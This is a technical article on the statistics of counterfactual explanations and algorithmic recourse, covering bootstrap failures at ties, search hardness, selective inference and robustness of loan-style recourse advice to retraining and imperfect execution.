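Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, traced failures of this kind to a missing derivative. The larger of two numbers varies smoothly as long as they differ. Where they are equal, it is only directionally differentiable, as *The Markup falsification Adaptative Set* (2026) notes. It has a slope in each direction, but no single linear approximation fits all directions. In the setting of Fang and Santos, the standard bootstrap fails whenever the estimate's large-sample distribution is not normal. This happens with the larger of two tied estimates, because the maximum of two normal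 variables is not normal.

The bootstrap correctly reproduces the errors in the two slopes, but not how those errors affect the maximum. An analyst can therefore keep the bootstrap for the slopes and handle the effect on the maximum separately, for instance by treating slopes as tied when they are within a margin that the analyst has to choose.

No correction removes the bias for all values of the true slopes. With normal errors, the average value of any estimator changes smoothly as the true slopes change, but the larger of the two true slopes has a kink where they are equal, so the estimator's average cannot match it everywhere. Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter proved a large-sample version of this in 2012.

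### Advice that has to jump

Ties also occur between directions, and these can affect the advice even if the model is known perfectly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider an explanation that gives each person a direction in which to change. The explanation provides recourse if the direction leads to a good enough outcome whenever one is within the person's reach. It is robust if the direction is a continuous function of the input, so that similar people get similar directions. They prove that for any nontrivial measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no explanation has both properties.

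One of the paper's examples shows why. An automatic check accepts a photograph if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's, and suppose the check requires x² ≥ 1 and the user can change x by at most 1.5. At x = −0.9, only making the person darker helps, because the other accepted region is 1.9 away. At x = 0.9, only making the person lighter helps. Every photograph in between can reach at least one of the two regions. As x rises from −0.9 to 0.9, a continuous explanation has to change from "darker" to "lighter", so it must be zero at some point. A user with that photograph gets no advice, even though they could change it enough to be accepted.

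Methods therefore have to give up either continuity or guaranteed recourse. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the input, is provably continuous, so there are models for which it fails to provide recourse. The nearest counterfactual provides recourse whenever one exists within reach, but it is discontinuous. It recommends a change of +0.98 for a photograph at x = 0.02 and −0.98 for one at x = −0.02. If measured brightness is uncertain by 0.05, an interval that covers both recommendations consists almost entirely of changes that the check would reject.

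Fokkema and colleagues note that some models, including linear ones, can avoid the conflict, and that an explanation can be a set of directions instead of a single one. The advice "make the person either lighter or darker" works on both sides of zero. Likewise, the lender with slopes of 0.52 and 0.50 can tell the applicant about both income and savings. The lender then doesn't have to choose which one to name, but the amounts still need margins of error.

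### Few customers nearby

The intervals above rely on a linear score, whose slope can be estimated from customers anywhere in the data. A more flexible model learns the shape of its boundary near the applicant mainly from people who resemble her, and there may be almost none. In the original loan example, the nearest approved point is 0.894 away. If all features are independent and normally distributed, the share of past applicants within that distance of the average applicant is 33 percent with two features, 0.006 percent with ten (less than one person in a dataset of 10,000), and about one in 50 billion with 20.

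*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how an auditor can check explanations without access to the model. In its framework, a local explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule meant to imitate the model there. The explanation's local loss is the probability that the rule and the model disagree on a random data point from the region. The auditor receives a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate how often the local loss exceeds a chosen threshold.

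Whether users can audit explanations by pooling their decisions depends mainly on the local mass, which is the share of the population that falls in the region an explanation covers. If the regions are so small that the sample rarely contains two people from the same one, there is nothing to check the rule against, and an invented explanation can't be told from a correct one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of people needed grows as the regions shrink, and they argue that in high dimensions the regions are often exponentially small. They conclude that users cannot audit such explanations by pooling their decisions, and that an auditor needs access to the model itself.

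One part of a counterfactual is easier to check, because a single query shows whether the lender approves (0.8, 0.4). The claim that no closer point would be approved covers the whole region around the applicant, so checking it runs into the same shortage of data. An auditor with access to the model could test invented records in that region, but would still need data on real customers to learn whether the limit model gives the same results.

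Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* how much the boundary can move without visibly affecting accuracy. They used large pretrained networks, called encoders, to turn images and texts into lists of numbers, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. From each test case, they searched within a fixed distance for a point with a different label. On handwritten digits, the search's success rate differed by 65 percentage points between two encoders whose accuracy differed by one point.

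Part of that gap may arise because the search used the same distance limit for both encoders, and a distance of 1 need not mean the same thing in each encoder's space. Their comparison of classifiers that shared an encoder and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights, avoids this problem. On film reviews with the encoder BERT, the classifiers had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but their success rates differed by up to 33 points. In one of the tests that combined film posters with plot summaries, success rates differed by up to 59 points and accuracy by up to 2.

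Every classifier was trained on the same data, so this variation is not sampling error in the usual sense. The default training objective in these experiments was regularised and has only one best solution. If all the classifiers used it, they presumably differed because training stopped before reaching that solution. Textbook standard errors for a logistic regression assume that training did reach it, so they would leave out this source of variation.

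Gemou and colleagues explain success with two quantities. The first is an approximate distance to the boundary, calculated as before by dividing a gap (the difference between the top two classes' scores) by a slope (how fast that difference changes). The second is the distance to the 20th nearest training example of the desired class. Together they predicted success on new cases better than boundary distance alone. Boundary distance matters, as expected for a search with a fixed range. The second quantity is more interesting because some searches crossed the boundary but ended where there were few examples of the new class, so little data supports the network's classification there.

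### A search that may miss the nearest point

For a neural network, even the counterfactual of the fitted model may be too hard to compute. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what is known about this difficulty. For single linear classifiers and single decision trees, there are algorithms whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For ReLU networks (a standard kind of neural network built from piecewise linear units) and for ensembles of models, finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient algorithm.

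Artelt and colleagues prove that guaranteeing even an approximate answer is just as hard. They study the penalised objective of Wachter and colleagues with yes-or-no inputs. Unless that common belief is wrong, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a value within any fixed factor of the best one, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and models that predict from the nearest training cases. The proofs encode a logic puzzle in the model, so that finding a good counterfactual amounts to solving the puzzle.

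These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee that a search has come close to the optimum. Ordinary searches may still do well on a network trained on loan data, which is unlikely to contain a hard logic puzzle. The theorems also settle little for continuous features such as income, where Artelt and colleagues describe the question as largely open.

Search error goes in only one direction, because a search cannot return a valid point nearer than the nearest one. If the returned point is valid, its distance is a guaranteed upper bound on the minimum distance for the fitted model. The average distance over 20 random starts is not a useful estimate of that minimum, and two standard errors either side of the average do not form a confidence interval for the minimum.

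Search error also distorts the bootstrap. If a lender refits its model on 200 bootstrap samples and runs one search on each, the resulting counterfactuals vary partly because the samples contain different customers and partly because of random error in the search. Repeating the search on a single fitted model shows how much variation the search alone produces. If the counterfactuals are just as scattered there, most of the bootstrap spread comes from the search.

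### Testing whether a feature matters

An analyst may want a yes-or-no answer instead of an interval, such as whether income mattered to a decision. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is at most 0.05 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the null hypothesis is true.

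The natural null hypothesis is that changing the feature leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) points out that this is always false for a dense model, such as a typical neural network, because the output depends on every input and any change alters it at least slightly. A statistical test is unnecessary, since one run of the model would show the change, and even a feature with a weight of 0.000001 would count as important.

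They therefore ask whether the output is surprising compared with what it would be if the feature had an uninformative value. The analyst chooses a distribution for such values given the other features, which is a reference distribution in the sense used here. Their Interpretability Randomization Test draws K replacement values, runs the model on each, and computes

p = (1 + number of draws with an output at least as extreme as the original) / (K + 1)

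Suppose an applicant has an income of 2 and average savings, so her score is 1 and the lender approves her. If replacement incomes come from a standard normal distribution, 2.3 percent of them give a score at least as high. With 99 draws, the p-value is typically around 0.03, so her income counts as important.

For the average applicant, who was refused, about half of the replacement incomes give a higher score and about half a lower one, so the same test gives a p-value of about 0.5 in either direction. Yet one standard deviation more income would get her the loan. A large p-value is therefore no argument against a counterfactual, because the test checks whether a feature's actual value had an unusual effect, not what a different value would have done.

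When they test many features at once, Burns and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the features reported as important. Their faster test, the One-Shot Feature Test, needs only one replacement per feature. If a feature is unimportant, replacing it is as likely to raise the output as to lower it. They can therefore use the number of changes that exceed a threshold in the wrong direction to estimate how many of those in the right direction are due to chance. If 40 words in a set of reviews exceed the threshold in the right direction and 3 exceed it in the wrong direction, the estimated rate is (1 + 3)/40, or 10 percent.

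The proof for the faster test requires the differences to be independent, but words in a sentence are not independent. In simulations with a target of 20 percent, the actual rate exceeded the target in only one setting, where it was 21.2 percent. But the tests sometimes detected almost no real effects. For a model with sudden jumps and correlated features, the randomization test detected none.

The larger weakness is the replacement distribution. In a photograph of an airship, an image-filling network replaced a patch of empty sky with something unrealistic. The predicted probability of "airship" fell from 0.97 to 0.81, and the sky counted as important under the test. The p-value was calculated correctly, but the test compared the sky with a poor substitute.

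If the question is only how a given model behaves, checking the model directly is better than any test. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat questions such as "would a higher income raise the score?" as hypotheses about a fixed model. Suppose a user must decide between two possible behaviours using only attributions from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, another popular attribution method. They prove that, for reasonably rich models, she cannot in general do better than random guessing, because very different models can share the same attributions. They recommend evaluating the model repeatedly near the input instead.

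### P-values after a search

A counterfactual search tries many changes and reports the best one. This selection invalidates the usual p-value, just as it biased the winning slope. If 20 features have no effect and an analyst tests each independently at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one appears significant. A search over continuous changes has infinitely many candidates to choose from. Burns and colleagues criticise explanation methods on these grounds when the methods optimise first and then assess the importance of what they found.

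Selective inference corrects for the choice by asking how surprising the result is among the results that would have led to the same choice. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, gives a simple recipe. Let s(x) be the probability that the analyst goes on to report a test whose p-value is x. The corrected p-value is then

p_selective = ∫₀ᵖ s(x) dx / ∫₀¹ s(x) dx

If a company reports only results with p-values up to 0.05, correcting for that selection turns a reported 0.03 into 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, which is no evidence against the null hypothesis. This correction is valid for all the commonly used p-values, but only if the analyst knows the selection rule.

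When an analyst reports the smallest of several independent p-values, the correction divides it by the second smallest. The lender's slopes of 0.52 and 0.50 are both at least five standard errors above zero, with p-values of about 0.0000001 and 0.0000003. Their ratio, the corrected p-value, is 0.35, so the test cannot confirm that the larger slope is positive. The 95 percent lower limit for that slope is about −1. Sood explains that this limit falls towards minus infinity as the smaller slope approaches the larger. The conditional method works well when one option is clearly ahead, but can be nearly useless close to a tie.

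The older approach is to compute limits that hold for all candidates at once. With two slopes, each one-sided limit must be about 1.95 standard errors below its estimate instead of 1.64. The winning slope is then above 0.32 with 95 percent confidence, so the applicant needs to change the recommended feature by at most 3.1 standard deviations. This method is valid even in a tie, but the margin grows with the number of features.

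Sood shows that an ordinary one-sided test, without correction, is enough to check that the winning feature's true slope is at least as large as the runner-up's. The test can wrongly support this claim only if the worse feature wins by a wide margin, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. If the two true slopes are equal, the claim is true. For slopes of 0.52 and 0.50, the p-value is 0.44, so the lender has no grounds for preferring income. With the original slopes of 1.0 and 0.5 and the same errors, the p-value is 0.0002.

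*si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) implements the conditional approach in software for images. In one application, a network trained on healthy brain scans generates a counterfactual, a picture of what a given scan would look like if it were healthy. The pixels that differ most between the two form a suspicious region, and the software tests whether that region is really brighter than the rest of the scan. An uncorrected test uses the same pixels both to choose the region and to test it. In the paper's examples, it gives small p-values even for people without a tumour, while the corrected p-values for these people are large.

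Other corrections work poorly here. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, far too many for a correction that counts them all, and there is no second image on which to repeat the test. Katsuoka and colleagues instead work out exactly which other images would have produced the same region. They can do this because their networks are piecewise linear and they assume that the noise in the image is normal with a known covariance.

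Even when the test is valid, a small corrected p-value means only that the region of the brain scan differs in true brightness, not that the network's decision depends on it.

### Random networks as a control

A test can also check whether an explanation reflects anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond. As an equivalent for explanation methods, the paper proposes applying the same method to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

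The analyst first chooses a number T that measures how good the explanation is. She computes it for the trained network and for B randomised copies, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as large) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The random weights preserve the network's architecture, so the comparison shows what training has added.

The paper tries this on probes, simple models used to test whether information can be read from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT did clearly better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised versions of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Much of the information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so beating chance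 shows little about what the network computes.

The experiments do not include counterfactuals, but the control would be easy to add. A search on a random network will usually also find a small change that alters the label, so the existence of such a change cannot serve as the test statistic T. For the robust networks of Woods and colleagues, T could be the share of people who recognise a donut in the altered sandwich. A lender could shuffle the repayment records among its customers, refit the model many times, and compare how well the resulting counterfactuals agree between two halves of the data.

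*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that rejecting this null hypothesis is a low bar. Rejection shows that the explanation reflects something the model learned, but not that the nearest approved point is (0.8, 0.4), or how far off that point might be. The paper also distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Better standard errors do not help with non-identifiability, and the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations.

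### Intervals that allow for the search

For a linear score, a lender can allow for the search before it starts. Henry Scheffé's method, from the 1950s, gives a lower limit for the score that holds at all inputs simultaneously. With three estimated coefficients (the constant and two slopes) it is

lower limit at x′ = estimated score at x′ − 2.80 × SE of that score

The factor is 2.80 instead of 1.96 because the limit has to hold at all points at once, including the one the search picks. The lender then looks for the nearest point whose lower limit is at least 0.

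If the original model's three coefficients have independent standard errors of 0.1, the score of 0 at (0.8, 0.4) has a lower limit of −0.38, so the lender cannot guarantee approval there. The nearest point with a lower limit of 0 is (1.17, 0.58). The applicant has to move 46 percent further to reach it, but the limit model would approve her there with at least 95 percent confidence. This guarantee does not depend on whether there was a tie or on how well the search worked. It covers only approval, so the lender cannot claim that (1.17, 0.58) is close to the limit model's nearest approved point.

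Splitting the data achieves something similar for any kind of search. The lender fits a model to half of its customers and uses it to find a counterfactual. It then fits a second model to the other half and estimates the score at that point, with an ordinary standard error. The usual test is valid because the second half played no part in choosing the point. Each standard error is about 40 percent larger than it would be with all the data. If the estimated coefficients are right, a one-sided 5 percent test would confirm approval at (1.17, 0.58) in about 63 percent of splits, and at (0.8, 0.4) in 5 percent.

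Both methods need a limit model and reliable standard errors for its score. Logistic regression meets these requirements if there are plenty of customers and training runs to completion. A neural network may meet neither, in which case a practical substitute is to retrain it many times and check whether the counterfactual remains valid. Neither method covers the real outcome, which needs different tools, such as conformal prediction sets.

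## Estimating whether a counterfactual survives a changed model or imperfect execution

To interpret the results of repeated retraining, a lender has to decide what might change. Suppose it tells the applicant to aim for (0.8, 0.4). It may retrain the model on data from newer customers before she applies again. It may also have had several equally accurate models to choose from when it refused her, and another branch may use a different one. Or the model may stay the same, but she ends up at (0.75, 0.41), where her score is −0.045 and the lender refuses her again.

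Estimating the probability of approval requires a distribution over future models, over today's alternative models, or over the errors the applicant makes in following the advice, depending on the case.

### Retraining the model many times

In *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) let the user list the changes to allow for, such as a new random seed or a resampled training set. Retraining from scratch with settings drawn from this list produces a distribution over models, which they call the admissible model space. The validity of a counterfactual is then the unknown probability p that a model drawn from this distribution gives it the desired prediction.

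Their method, BetaRCE, retrains k models and counts how many accept the counterfactual. Suppose that every value of p is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). If all k models accept, the posterior for p is a Beta distribution with density (k + 1)pᵏ, so

Pr(p < 0.9) = 0.9ᵏ⁺¹

Under a uniform prior, if every model tested accepts the counterfactual, the probability that its validity is below 90 percent is 5.2 percent for 27 models and 4.7 percent for 28. A lender that wants to be 95 percent sure that validity is at least 90 percent needs 28 acceptances out of 28, or 44 out of 45 if one model rejects the counterfactual. To be equally sure that validity is at least 99 percent, it needs 298 out of 298.

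The prior matters with so few models. Stępka and colleagues say they use the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. With that prior, 18 out of 18 would be enough. But their table of attainable bounds matches the uniform prior.

BetaRCE starts from a counterfactual found by another method. It samples points in a sphere around that counterfactual and halves the radius until no sampled point passes the test. It then samples in increasingly large shells until at least one point passes, and returns the passing point closest to the initial counterfactual. The lender can store the retrained models and reuse them for every applicant.

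The experiments used four datasets with 569 to 6,497 records. Stępka and colleagues changed the architecture of a neural network, resampled its training data with the bootstrap, or changed only its random seed. In each setting they checked counterfactuals against newly retrained networks, 2,700 checks in all. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid on two of the datasets, first as produced by Growing Spheres, an ordinary search method, and then after BetaRCE moved them with a target of 90 percent. The last column gives the increase in average distance from the original record, measured as the sum of absolute changes.

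| Dataset and change | Valid before | Valid after | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, architecture | 93.9% | 97.5% | 19% |
| Diabetes, bootstrap | 85.2% | 93.7% | 19% |
| Diabetes, seed | 85.3% | 90.2% | 8% |
| HELOC, architecture | 86.2% | 93.5% | 5% |
| HELOC, bootstrap | 79.4% | 88.0% | 62% |
| HELOC, seed | 75.2% | 90.2% | 4% |

BetaRCE missed its target for HELOC with bootstrap retraining, even though it moved the counterfactuals furthest there. Stępka and colleagues call the shortfall negligible and attribute it to the confidence level, which allows for occasional errors. This is hard to accept because, in their appendix, average validity under bootstrap retraining was 81 to 89 percent when another search method, DiCE, supplied the starting points, below the target on all four datasets. If nearly every returned point had a validity of at least 90 percent, the averages should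 have been above 90.

The search itself may be the cause. The Beta calculation is correct for a point chosen without looking at the retrained models, but BetaRCE tries many points and keeps one that the stored models accept. Searching along a single line does little harm. If the lender moves outwards until all 28 models accept, the chance that validity is still below 90 percent is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2 percent. A search in many directions can find a point that these particular models happen to accept even though its true validity is too low. A point with a true validity of 85 percent has only a 1 percent chance of being accepted by all 28 models, but the chance that at least one of 100 such points is accepted by all 28 would be 65 percent if their results were independent. Neighbouring points give similar results, so the real effect is smaller. As with splitting the data, the lender can avoid the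 problem by testing the returned point on a second set of retrained models.

RobX, an older method without such a guarantee, did better in the difficult HELOC case. It evaluates a point using the current model's outputs at random points around it. With one choice of settings, 95.7 percent of its counterfactuals stayed valid, and they were closer to the original records than BetaRCE's (3.94 against 4.50). With another, only 81.4 percent stayed valid. BetaRCE's advantage is that users can choose its settings without tuning them to the dataset.

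### Limits on how far the weights can move

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so other researchers perturb the existing model's weights instead. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, assume that no weight will change by more than some amount δ. They replace each weight with the interval from δ below it to δ above it and compute the range of outputs the model could then give. A counterfactual is robust if even the lowest output in this range gives the desired prediction.

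For the lender's linear score this is simple arithmetic. If each of the three coefficients can change by up to 0.1, the score at (0.8, 0.4) can be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.22. The lowest possible score at an alternative with positive income and savings is

−1.1 + 0.9 × income + 0.4 × savings

The nearest point where this reaches 0 is (1.02, 0.45), which is 25 percent further away than (0.8, 0.4). Every model within the limits approves her there, so the guarantee does not depend on probability.

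For ReLU networks, Jiang and colleagues find the lowest output with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that here uses 0-or-1 variables to record whether each unit is on or off. Solving it can become very slow. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether the allowed changes include both a network that accepts a given point and one that refuses it. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed solution, here a pair of such networks, is easy to check. Like the proofs of Artelt and colleagues, this one encodes a logic puzzle in the network, with the allowed choices of certain weights standing for "true" and "false".

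Marzari and colleagues therefore draw n sets of weights at random within the limits and check whether all the resulting networks accept the counterfactual. If the true share of accepting networks were R or lower, the chance that all n accept would be at most Rⁿ. With n = 1,378 and R = 0.995 this is 0.001, so a counterfactual that passes is valid for at least 99.5 percent of the allowed changes, with 99.9 percent confidence. (Their text misstates the remaining share, 0.005, as 0.05.) The reasoning is almost the same as for BetaRCE's 28 models, but perturbing weights takes so much less computation than retraining that they can test over a thousand networks. Their algorithm doubles δ until a sampled network rejects the counterfactual, then narrows down the largest δ that passes.

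The random test is far more lenient than the worst-case one. Suppose 10,000 weights affect the score equally and additively. Changing all of them by δ in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 times the effect of one such change. If each weight instead changes independently and at random within ±δ, the harmful and helpful changes largely cancel, and the score falls by less than 150 times that effect in 99.5 percent of cases. Retraining instead changes many weights together in whatever way fits the new data, so surviving 99.5 percent of random changes does not imply a 99.5 percent chance of surviving retraining.

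The experiments show how loosely the limits relate to what happens. Marzari and colleagues trained one network on half of each dataset and a second one on all of it. They used the first network to generate 50 counterfactuals per dataset with each test and checked them on the second:

| Dataset | Assumed limit δ | Largest actual change | Still valid, worst-case test | Still valid, random test | Distance, worst-case test | Distance, random test |
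|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 100% | 100% | 0.212 | 0.077 |
| no2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 100% | 100% | 0.059 | 0.042 |
| Small Business Administration | 0.11 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 100% | 94% | 0.031 | 0.028 |

The weights moved beyond the assumed limit on every dataset, so neither guarantee applied, yet almost all the counterfactuals survived. Marzari and colleagues conclude that worst-case tests may be stricter than necessary, and the shorter distances support this. But checking 50 counterfactuals on one retrained network samples only one network from the distribution. Under BetaRCE's method, one success in one trial shows only that validity is above 22 percent, with 95 percent credibility.

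Limits on weight changes are also hard to interpret. Reordering a network's hidden units can change individual weights greatly without affecting any prediction, while a tiny change in a few weights can reverse a decision near the boundary. Hamman and colleagues instead assume that the output at each point, averaged over retrained models, equals the current model's output. Marzari and colleagues show that neither assumption implies the other, so a guarantee under one need not hold under the other. Hamman's assumption is doubtful at a counterfactual, because a search tends to pick points that the current model scores more favorably than retrained models would on average.

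### Other models that predict equally well

A lender could train the same architecture on the same records with a different random seed and get a different network. In Stępka and colleagues' experiments, changing only the seed invalidated about as many counterfactuals as resampling the training data. For Growing Spheres, a new seed invalidated 15 percent of counterfactuals on the diabetes data and 25 percent on HELOC, compared with 15 and 21 percent for resampling. For DiCE, a new seed invalidated 8 and 18 percent, compared with 11 and 22 percent for resampling.

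Research on recourse under model multiplicity goes back at least to a 2020 paper by Martin Pawelczyk and co-authors, which found that recourse requiring only a small change often fails under another model. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) looks for a single change that works for every model in a list of similarly accurate ones, which may include linear models, neural networks and decision trees. The user limits the size of the change, and the method, ORPM, looks for the point within that limit whose lowest score across all the models is highest. Kinjo's average over models, by contrast, can favour a point that only one of them accepts.

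ORPM treats the problem as a repeated game. It starts by giving all models equal weight and finds the point with the lowest weighted loss. It then gives more weight to the models that are least satisfied with that point, and repeats. For convex problems with losses between 0 and 1, Jabbari proves that after T rounds with n models, the average of the points found is within

2 √(ln n / T)

of the best achievable worst-case loss, apart from errors in the search itself. With 24 models and 200 rounds this is 0.25, which says little on a scale from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing the experiments' target of 0.005 in this way would take about 500,000 rounds. In practice the results settled much sooner. On five of the six datasets, validity was the same after 200 rounds as after 1,000 in 132 of 135 settings.

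Jabbari also measured how much harder it is to satisfy many models than one. On German Credit, with 24 linear models and a budget of 2 standard deviations, 92.5 percent of people on average could satisfy a single model. Only 64.4 percent could satisfy every model if allowed a different change for each, and 57.2 percent could satisfy all of them with a single change. ORPM found such a change for 57.1 percent, so in nearly all of its failures no such change existed. A budget of 5 raised its success to 99.7 percent. Trees were harder to satisfy. With five decision trees on COMPAS, ORPM succeeded for 62.5 percent of people at a budget of 2 and for only 78.5 percent at 10.

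A change that satisfies every model on a list may still fail on other models. Jabbari drew 50 further models of the same kind and counted how often all 50 accepted the result. With linear models on COMPAS and a budget of 2, success fell from 59.5 percent on the 24 listed models to 30.5 percent on the new ones. The most extreme case was a method that finds the nearest point accepted by all of 12 neural networks. On most datasets it did as well as ORPM on the listed networks, but all 50 new networks accepted its results at most 2 percent of the time. That point usually lies on the boundary of the strictest listed network, so any new network that is slightly stricter there rejects it. ORPM uses the rest of the budget to move away from that boundary. On COMPAS, with a budget of 3, it succeeded for 92 percent of people on the listed networks and 90 percent on the new ones, but on German Credit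 the figure dropped from 94 to 20 percent.

Requiring all 50 models to accept a point is very strict. If each model accepted it with a probability of 98 percent, independently of the others, all 50 would accept it only 36 percent of the time, so the low figures don't show that a typical new model would refuse it. An applicant who will face one model cares more about BetaRCE's p, whereas someone who plans to apply to several lenders may want a point that all of them accept.

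ElliCE, which is designed to cover a continuous range of nearly optimal linear models instead of a list, did worse than ORPM on the listed models but often did better on new ones. On the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, 99 percent of ElliCE's counterfactuals were valid under all the new models, compared with none of ORPM's. But that test allowed both methods changes of up to 50 standard deviations, and hardly any borrower could make so large a change.

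Requiring a counterfactual to satisfy many models can affect groups differently. On COMPAS, with 24 linear models, the gap in success rates between men and women grew from 7.0 to 16.5 percentage points when the budget rose from 1 to 2. On Give Me Some Credit, the gap between people under 40 and older people shrank from 36.7 to 19.6 points when the budget rose from 5 to 10. The confidence intervals are often wide, but a single validity figure for everyone could hide gaps this large.

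### Carrying out the advice inexactly

If the model stays the same, the remaining uncertainty is in how closely the applicant follows the recommended change. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who needs a raise of $500 and gets $505 or $499.95. Its recourse invalidation rate is the probability that such an error undoes the approval.

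For a linear score the rate follows in a few steps. Suppose the applicant misses the target for each feature by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With weights w, her score then differs from the score s at the advised point by a normal error with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The lender refuses her if this error is below −s, which has probability

Φ( −s / (σ‖w‖) ) = Φ( −t / σ )

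where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t = s/‖w‖ is how far the advised point lies beyond the decision boundary. On the boundary itself she fails half the time. One standard deviation beyond it she fails 16 percent of the time, and at 1.645 standard deviations 5 percent. The number of features makes no difference, because only errors at right angles to the boundary matter.

With σ = 0.1, the advice with a 5 percent failure rate is (0.95, 0.47) instead of (0.8, 0.4), which is 18 percent further away. The 5 percent rate assumes that her errors in income and savings are independent and average zero. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because a disappointing raise also leaves her less to save, the failure rate at the new point is 9 percent. If the errors are independent but she falls short by an average of 0.1 in each feature, the rate is 38 percent. People who are trying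 to earn and save more probably fall short of their targets more often than they exceed them.

For other models, Pawelczyk and colleagues approximate the score near the advised point with a linear function. Their method, PROBE, minimises the sum of three penalties: one for missing the desired score, one for distance, and one for any amount by which the estimated failure rate exceeds a limit the user chooses. They tested it with σ = 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1 and estimated each actual failure rate from 10,000 random errors. On Adult with a logistic regression, counterfactuals from the search of Wachter and colleagues had an average failure rate of 46 percent at a distance of 0.62 (the sum of absolute changes), while those from PROBE, with a limit of 35 percent, had a rate of 34 percent at a distance of 1.56. On Give Me Some Credit, PROBE reduced the rate from 45 to 24 percent and increased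 the distance only from 0.49 to 0.60.

The increase on Adult is much larger than the formula requires. Lowering the failure rate from 46 to 34 percent takes 0.31 standard deviations, or a Euclidean distance of 0.031. Even if this distance were spread evenly over all 14 attributes, it would add about 0.12 to the sum of absolute changes, but PROBE added 0.94. Most of the extra distance therefore seems to come from how PROBE searches rather than from robustness itself.

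Pawelczyk and colleagues say that PROBE's changes are about a third as large as those of earlier robust methods and also more robust. Their results for logistic regression support only the claim about size. ROAR, one of the earlier methods, made changes roughly two to five times as large as PROBE's, but its failure rate was essentially zero on all three datasets, compared with 24 to 34 percent for PROBE. With neural networks, ROAR's average change on Adult was 19.8, compared with 1.43 for PROBE, and ROAR found a valid change for only 6 percent of people on Give Me Some Credit.

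A user may prefer a guarantee that covers every error up to some size. For uncertainty about a person's starting record, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, call an action robust only if it works for every record in a set around that person's, allowing for the action's causal effects. This definition doesn't require probabilities, but meeting it can require a much larger change. With 20 features, a ball that contains 95 percent of normally distributed errors has a radius of 5.6σ, so with a linear score and no causal effects, the action must go 5.6σ beyond the boundary. Under the formula above, 1.645σ is enough for a 5 percent failure rate. The extra distance protects against errors that point straight at the boundary, which rarely occur by chance.

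### Several changes at once

An applicant who needs two years to follow the advice will probably be scored by a retrained model and miss her targets slightly. Adding the failure rates from retraining and from missed targets can understate the risk, because a slightly stricter model and a small shortfall may each be harmless alone but lead to a refusal together. Suppose the retrained model's three coefficients vary independently around their present values with a standard deviation of 0.1, and her error on each target has the same standard deviation. At (1.0, 0.5), the current score is 0.25. A retrained model would refuse her 4.8 percent of the time if she reached that point exactly, and the current model would refuse her 1.3 percent of the time with the errors in her record. With both the retrained model and the errors, she would be refused about 9 percent of the time, more than the sum of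 the two rates. A lender can estimate the combined rate by drawing a model and an error together and applying BetaRCE's calculation to the pairs.

All these figures depend on having the right distribution of changes, and the published tests have mostly trained the new models on data from the same population as the old ones. Stępka and colleagues tested counterfactuals prepared for one kind of change against another. Those prepared for a new architecture stayed valid 91.3 percent of the time under that change and 86.5 percent under bootstrap retraining. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold in such cases, but even in this test all the models learned from the same data. Two of Marzari and colleagues' datasets contain known population shifts, but the records were shuffled before they were split, so the second network saw the same mix of cases as the first.

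If a recession leads the lender to lower the constant in its score from −1 to −1.2, the failure rate at (1.0, 0.5) rises from 4.8 to 37 percent, even if she follows the advice exactly. Retraining on bootstrap samples of past customers would not reveal this risk. The lender could include tighter lending policies in its distribution over models, but it would have to judge how likely they are.

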